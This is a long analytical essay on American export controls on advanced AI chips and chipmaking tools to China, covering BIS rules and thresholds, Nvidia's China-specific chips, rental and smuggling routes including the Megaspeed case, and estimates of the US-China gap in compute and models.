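ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. It has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed a sale. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with ASML's older deep ultraviolet immersion machines by printing each layer several times, though this costs more and spoils more chips.

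Washington needs allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, because Chinese factories could otherwise buy many of the same machines from Japan. In 2023, after talks with the Biden administration, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of this equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced immersion lithography machines. Each government decides on its own licences, and each has at times been less strict than Washington wanted.

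### How the rules reach companies abroad

BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed company American goods needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. A listed company can get around this by buying through a subsidiary or a new firm. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended that change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

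The list alone also does little to restrict goods made in other countries. After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, American firms needed licences to supply it, but TSMC in Taiwan could still make its chips. In May 2020 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. That August it widened the rule to almost any chip made with American technology and meant for Huawei. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so TSMC had to stop making Huawei's chips.

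BIS used the same combination in October 2023 against two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Factories that make chips for these companies need a licence before sending the chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In October 2022 BIS went beyond restricting named companies. It began to require licences to send advanced AI chips to anyone in China, and to send machines to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help those factories, which made it harder for the factories to maintain the machines they already had.

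### Which chips need a licence?

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it did arithmetic very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as its A100 chip but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could legally sell it to China.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of data exchange. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) instead relies on total processing performance, or TPP:

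**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out that difference.

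BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could avoid the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Under the 2023 rule, the controls covered a data-centre chip that met any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

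The table applies them to three Nvidia chips, using their speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | MacTOPS | TPP | Density | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | about 495 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 74 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with this rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the second test's threshold, and its density is slightly below the third's.

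TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a finished model. To produce each word, the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory, and it often spends more time fetching than calculating. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, so it runs models much better than its TPP suggests and can be very useful to a Chinese company with many customers.

### From China to most of the world

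In October 2023, BIS issued separate rules on chips, chipmaking equipment and the Entity List, and kept its licence requirement for the whole of China, according to the National Law Review. From November of that year, a company headquartered in China also needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the country, including Singapore. Some exporters later became unsure whether this requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

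The rules don't cover chip sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, because the chips don't leave the country. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls this a loophole. He gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, which can buy AI chips without a licence. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped develop the 2022 controls.

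In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule and tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A companion rule added more companies to the Entity List. The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A Chinese designer with a good processor would now struggle to find memory fast enough for it. BIS still allowed some exports to less advanced factories, so American toolmakers kept some of their Chinese customers.

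The Biden administration issued two more rules days before it left office in January 2025. One, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close partners. JD Supra lists Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among these partners. It would also have controlled the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of some advanced models.

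The other, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, governed who could order chips from manufacturers such as TSMC. It required them to presume that any advanced processor they made was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. Without the foundry rule, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip through a third country might have paid a factory there to make a chip for it.

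In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which industry and allied governments had protested. The announcement also left some doubt about the foundry rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China warned BIS that manufacturers might think they could now send unfinished chips to unapproved designers outside China without checking them. He said such exports had already helped Huawei.

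### Selling China the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published limit. BIS can impose a requirement on one company by letter, so a chip designed to fit the rule may still need a licence. The White House reversed the decision a few months later and asked for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

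John Moolenaar of the House committee then proposed a "rolling technical threshold". CSET explained that it would have let American companies sell China only chips marginally better than those it could make itself. A fixed limit leaves China further behind as the best American chips improve. Moolenaar's limit would instead rise whenever Chinese chips improved, so American companies would keep some sales without giving China a large jump in ability.

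In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered Chinese companies to cancel their purchases of the RTX6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. CSET thought this might reflect confidence in Chinese chips or be a tactic to get better American ones.

Trump offered a better one that December. He agreed to sales of the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), included these:

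- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers and stop unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment before export.

The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China had to enter the United States for testing. The government could charge a tariff when they arrived.

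In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries approved by Beijing. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

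Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China rose in the autumn and then stopped. They reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, but she didn't say why. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government was restricting imports to make the country less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

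American controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing's import policy apparently kept those chips out of mainland data centres. Washington's permission did not win Nvidia the lasting market that supporters of the sales had hoped for, and opponents can't credit American rules with keeping out chips whose sale Washington had approved.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an American chip could usually rent one. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install Nvidia's best chips and let engineers in Shanghai train models on them.

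BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that freedom. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parents are headquartered in one of those places. American export law counts awareness that something is very likely as knowledge, so suppliers can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking questions.

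Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports a limit of 12 million in combined total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s. This is low for a company that wants to train leading models, since DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips in early 2025. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several working as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre buys its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

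A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many sites. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for running finished models. The rule is therefore better suited to slowing China's development of AI than to limiting China's use of it.

BIS exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media because it thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to a company like ByteDance. It may be hard to police, because the chips that run a recommendation system can also train a language model, and the data centre's owner may not know which job a customer is running.

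Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips already abroad, so it is threatening to withhold the next ones. Morrison Foerster says BIS also makes "contestable" statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal. An owner who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions can fairly object to those statements. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

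The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The rule's effect will still depend heavily on BIS, whose staff will review applications case by case and decide how to treat unclear arrangements. If they approve most applications, Chinese companies will lose much less than the text suggests.

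### Five countries and the chip foundries

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that chips sold there may end up with someone else. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, passed Nvidia chips to China. Chinese owners can control a company registered in Singapore, and the new rule lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave.

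Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption should make diversion harder, because Washington can punish American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage in a growing market.

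The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The department also said it might punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. At the same time, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had written to require licenses for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration has gone back to the older license requirements for countries such as China and Russia, and has added five more countries.

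For chip foundries, BIS closed two routes around the presumption of January 2025. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026), manufacturers had been able to ship an advanced processor without a licence in any of three situations:

1. The American government had approved or authorized the chip's designer.
2. The foundry itself had checked that the chip was not a restricted one.
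3. An approved packaging company had confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

The transistor test let through many ordinary processors but stopped the largest AI chips, such as the H100, which has about 80 billion transistors. A Chinese company could still set up a firm in Southeast Asia, design chips small enough to pass, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese factory. BIS no longer accepts the foundry's own check or the transistor test for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, the five newly added countries or certain others. Unless these designers have approval or authorization, the manufacturer needs a licence.

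Honest designers in those countries will have more paperwork. BIS (2026) had already given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and they may count as authorized for 180 days after applying. Authorized designers face extra checks and quarterly reports, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Korean packaging companies, which make up six of the 24 approved, fear losing business. McGuire welcomed the foundry changes because the government had not been fully enforcing the Biden rule.

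### What Congress may add

A president can undo most of these rules without asking Congress, as Trump showed with the H200. Three bills now before Congress would put some of the restrictions into law.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows companies to sell to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would therefore leave Trump's decision to allow H200 sales in place, but stop him from doing the same for a better chip.

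The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on chipmaking machines. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, including the older ones it can still sell there. ASML is Dutch, so Washington would have to persuade the Netherlands to stop the sales or use the foreign direct product rule against an ally's most important technology company. The Chip Security Act, as first introduced in 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are.

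On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that day that the text included the three bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days, with support from both parties.

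## Have the chip controls kept China behind?

The chip controls have probably kept China well behind in computing power and chipmaking, but Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap by smuggling restricted chips, renting chips abroad and learning from American models. The effect of the controls is harder to judge because nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

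### Compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite photographs. The type, size and number of cooling units show how much heat a building can get rid of, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can use. Signs such as moving fans suggested that three of the four main buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that these buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

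That comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same performance on paper. The true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Comparing the largest sites is most useful for judging who can train a very large model in one place. National totals matter more for running models, because a country can spread its chips over many sites. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Rhodium expects the American total to peak at about seven times the Chinese one in 2027 if Washington takes a looser approach to controls. Kahl's estimates of each country's share of the world's AI compute give the same ratio.

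### Making chips

In 2025 McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia on ChinaTalk's podcast *AI Hardware Net Assessment* by multiplying the power of each company's chips by the number it could make. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's at the time, and he expected Nvidia's best to be 26 times as powerful in late 2027, based on the companies' published plans.

To match Nvidia's total output in 2027, Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips. McGuire calculated that this would take 11 million silicon wafers, even on generous assumptions about how many chips would work. TSMC produces about 17 million wafers a year for all its customers.

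McGuire seems to have underestimated Huawei's production. He gave weight to a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI now puts the figure at 800,000, many of them with foreign parts, and expects 1.5 million in 2026. But his conclusion still holds. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 2026 output into 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The most favourable assumptions for Huawei raise that share only to 6%. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of America's, according to Feith in *AI American Dream*.

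Shortages of the most advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory hold Huawei back, and American controls contribute to both. Without those machines, its manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

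Huawei's history is some of the best evidence that controls on chipmaking work. According to McGuire, it designed an AI chip in 2019 that was the most powerful in the world on paper, and TSMC made it. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. Huawei could still design chips but had lost its manufacturer. This supports the 2020 rule against Huawei and the controls on chipmaking machines, but it is much weaker evidence for the ban on selling China finished chips.

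Chips that are years behind can still be useful. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei has designed the Ascend 950 around its shortage of fast memory. An AI model first processes the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates a reply, which requires fetching data from memory repeatedly. Huawei makes one version of the chip with cheaper, slower memory for the first stage and saves its fast memory for another version that suits the second. Epoch AI thinks the version with faster memory could match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, assuming it costs about $20,000.

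Huawei is therefore more competitive at running models than its share of total output suggests. Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for months. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training. Even if Chinese chips can train the best models, Chinese companies still need enough chips.

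### Models

The gap in models is much smaller, and estimates of it vary:

| Who | When | How far behind China is |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US official, quoted by Farrell | January 2025 | 6 to 18 months |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | About 2 to 3 months |
| Chan | April 2026 | "Several months or more" |
| Most experts, according to VandeHei | 2026 | About half a year |

Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, says the gap was once 12 to 14 months and narrowed while Washington tightened its controls. He doesn't explain how he measured the gap.

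How far behind Chinese models appear depends on the test. A weaker model can come within a few points of the best models on a benchmark where they all score close to 100%, but it might fall far behind them on a task that takes days. Chan finds a clear American lead across many benchmarks, including long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Suppose American companies release a model in October and a better one in January, and a Chinese company matches the January model in July. China is then six months behind in July, but it was eight months behind in June, when its best model only matched the October one. Graylin compares Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year with the American models available at the time of their release, when the gap looks smallest.

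Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If an American company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches it two months after the release, the Chinese company is five months behind. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but American companies have said more about doing so.

Distillation can make a Chinese developer look more independent than it is. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs of two House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Graylin doubts this, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and American laboratories distil models too. Both could be right, since a talented laboratory can still save time by copying. Distillation reduces the compute a laboratory needs to catch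 up, but it is less useful for taking the lead.

About half a year is therefore a more believable estimate of the US lead than two or three months. That is still a small lead for a country with roughly seven times China's compute.

### The Megaspeed case

The best-known case of suspected chip smuggling involves Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

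In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. McGuire recounts that about three weeks later Alice Huang, who controlled Megaspeed, transferred it to a newly created Singaporean company. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days after that. The company had no customers or experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

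Alibaba nevertheless became Megaspeed's main customer. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a source quoted in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and its suppliers shipped them without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company.

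Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad at the time, so Alibaba's payment does not prove that anyone broke the law. Investigators wanted to know whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company and whether its chips had gone to China.

American officials began investigating in 2024, and Singapore followed in February 2025. That June, officials from both countries inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. According to McGuire, Megaspeed still received chips from other Nvidia customers, perhaps including Aivres. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted export-control officials.

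On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List.

On 8 December the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. AsiaOne's *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Shao of conspiring with a co-founder and a former sales manager of the American server maker Super Micro to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors say that the three ordered servers through various companies, but that Shao admitted in text messages that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Some of the servers allegedly went to a customer that appears to be Alibaba.

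The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the other two are fugitives. A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals". The $2.5 billion covers the whole alleged scheme, so Megaspeed's share may be smaller.

Megaspeed has said that inspections found "no evidence" of violations. Nvidia said in November that investigators had "debunked" the claims the previous year, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. No court has yet tested the allegations, but the indictment has made Nvidia's statement much harder to defend.

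### How many chips got through?

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). McGuire adds that Huang said he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. Huang said he hadn't known that Megaspeed was diverting chips and couldn't answer for who his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not tell them.

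Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of "repeatedly" having "lied to the American people" to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible violations.

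The technology news site The Information reported that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, the largest published estimate for one network. Tom's Hardware reports in *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* that most were H100s and H200s. Together, the chips would provide about three times the compute at Horinger. Chinese companies have also rented a lot of compute abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*.

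| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 |
| Rented abroad in 2026 (ServerNews) | About 1 million |
| Smuggled by one network up to November 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | About 240,000 |

These figures suggest that renting mattered more than smuggling, and that Chinese companies got more compute from rented foreign chips in 2026 than Huawei could make that year. Adding the figures together would be misleading, because they cover different periods and Huawei also sells chips to customers who don't train AI models. ServerNews reported a forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but the forecast was made before Washington restricted rentals in November.

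No public estimate of China's compute is precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials can't know how China uses compute unless they make cloud companies identify their customers.

Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would find it hard to hide $100 billion worth, and the known cases fall between those amounts. So far he seems right that smuggling alone can't supply millions of chips, but Chinese companies can also rent chips in Malaysia without smuggling them.

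In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement against smuggling and rentals, and no more licences for the H200, would give the United States 12 times as much compute as China in 2027, instead of seven times. If American compute were the same in both cases, China would have about 40% less under the stricter controls. The controls had a large gap in them until November 2026, so their record may understate what complete controls could do.

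### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Graylin thinks denying chips to China has sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, although these remain one or two generations behind. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's. The controls gave Huawei customers whose money and feedback can help it improve. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

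Supporters of controls reply that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. Beijing set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set goals for replacing foreign components. Huawei was already designing leading AI chips in 2019. So the controls didn't create the ambition, although they probably made it more urgent. Chan says China's "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips began after the controls did.

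The controls have given China's factories more reason to develop their own lithography machines, but have also left them making worse chips than they could have made with ASML's best machines. On Epoch AI's estimates, the lost machines and memory have so far mattered more than the extra effort, and Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. After that, Chinese lithography machines and Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits could start to narrow the gap.

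The controls may therefore widen the gap this decade and narrow it in the next. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 would have good reason to accept that tradeoff, but someone who expects it in 2050 would have much less.

Critics also say that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories more efficient. Graylin cites DeepSeek, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that industry constraints, along with Beijing's priorities, have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. This is plausible, since a company with few chips has more to gain from using them well. But American companies can adopt the same methods, many of which Chinese laboratories publish, and apply them to far more chips. Efficiency helps China more with running models, because a cheap model that is good enough can spread widely even if it isn't the best.

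### Keeping China dependent on American chips

Huang and Sacks think it is better to sell China American chips and keep it dependent on them. Every chip Nvidia sells to a Chinese company is a sale Huawei loses, and every program written for Nvidia's chips makes switching more expensive. If relations worsened, Washington could threaten to stop the supply.

Chinese developers have reasons to stay with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

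The main obstacle to keeping China dependent on American chips is the Chinese government, which has restricted imports of the H200 and won't let most companies buy it. Washington can't undo Beijing's suspicion by approving more licences, even if, as supporters of sales could argue, Beijing became suspicious only because Washington had cut it off before.

China could also weaken the threat of a later cutoff by building up a large stock of Nvidia chips first, since chips already sold would keep working. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

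Renting gives Washington more leverage, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer immediately. Rhodium Group modelled a policy under which Chinese companies rent through large American providers. In its model, the American lead in compute falls from seven times in 2027 to five times in 2030 if China struggles to expand its own production, and to three times if it succeeds. Dependence on American providers might therefore give Washington influence over China while reducing the American lead.

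McGuire also warns that allowing the sale of chips slightly better than China's best gives American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had brought up Huang's 2025 remark that China was "nanoseconds behind". McGuire agreed that it was "patently false", and the production figures support this.

### Lost sales and minerals

The controls have cost Nvidia a lot of money, but it can afford the loss. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs. Its revenue from data-centre computing chips was still $33.8 billion, up 50% on the year before. Other customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so it could replace many of the lost sales. Losing the Chinese market might hurt Nvidia more if spending on AI fell.

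Chinese retaliation affects many more companies. On 3 December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors, optical equipment and ammunition. In October 2025, ten days after BIS widened the reach of the Entity List, Beijing announced broad new controls on rare earths. The two governments suspended both the Entity List change and the rare earth controls the following month.

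The chip rules weren't the only cause, since tariffs were part of the same dispute in 2025, but retaliation helped China win a delay. On ChinaTalk, McGuire had argued that the United States had "escalation dominance" in a trade war, meaning it could harm China more at each step than China could harm it. He may have been right about the total damage, but a president also has to consider factories that can't get magnets.

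The threat of retaliation has not stopped Washington altogether. For example, Washington restricted rentals days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. But Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to either strict controls or open sales. Each new rule therefore risks retaliation, which estimates of compute don't include, and that risk will fall only as the United States and its allies find other suppliers.

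### China without the controls

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in compute between the US and China, while critics point out that the gap between the two countries' models is small. Neither gap alone shows what effect the controls had.

Without export controls, China would probably have bought many more Nvidia chips, but it might still have had far less compute than the United States. Chan blames both the controls and a shortage of capital for the constraints on Chinese laboratories. Alibaba plans to spend much less than its American rivals, and cheaper chips would not have made up the whole difference, so some of the sevenfold gap would exist even without the controls.

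The gap in models is just as hard to interpret. If Chinese models are six months behind, they might have been 12 months behind with stricter controls, or equal to American ones with none. Critics who say the controls sped up China's chip industry have the same problem, because nobody knows how many chips SMIC would have made with free access to foreign machines.

Comparisons over time help a little. Huawei's decline after it lost access to TSMC is strong evidence that the controls hurt it, because the change was sudden and its designers were still good. Graylin's observation that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while controls tightened is weaker evidence that the controls failed. In those years smuggling and chip rentals were growing, distillation was getting easier, and American companies were sharing methods that anyone could use.

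The next two years should provide better evidence. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to comply with the new rule on rentals. If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will have fewer chips for large training runs and experiments, and their models should fall further behind. If they stay about six months behind through 2028 even though they have much less compute, the chip claim will look weaker. A wider gap wouldn't prove the claim, because the US government is also trying to stop distillation and American models may be improving faster for other reasons.

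### Chinese models in American companies

The American lead in compute has not stopped Chinese models from spreading in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee's report found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The report also found that no American open-weight model matches their performance at a similar price.

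American companies using Chinese open-weight models include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Graylin writes that Cursor's maker said it had trained its own advanced coding model, when it had actually adapted Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Graylin also says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, were Chinese.

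Chip controls can do little about this. A developer needs chips to train a model, but once anyone can download it, its users supply the chips to run it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's own data centres help Chinese models spread. A shortage of chips may encourage Chinese companies to release their models for download, since they would struggle to serve many foreign customers themselves.

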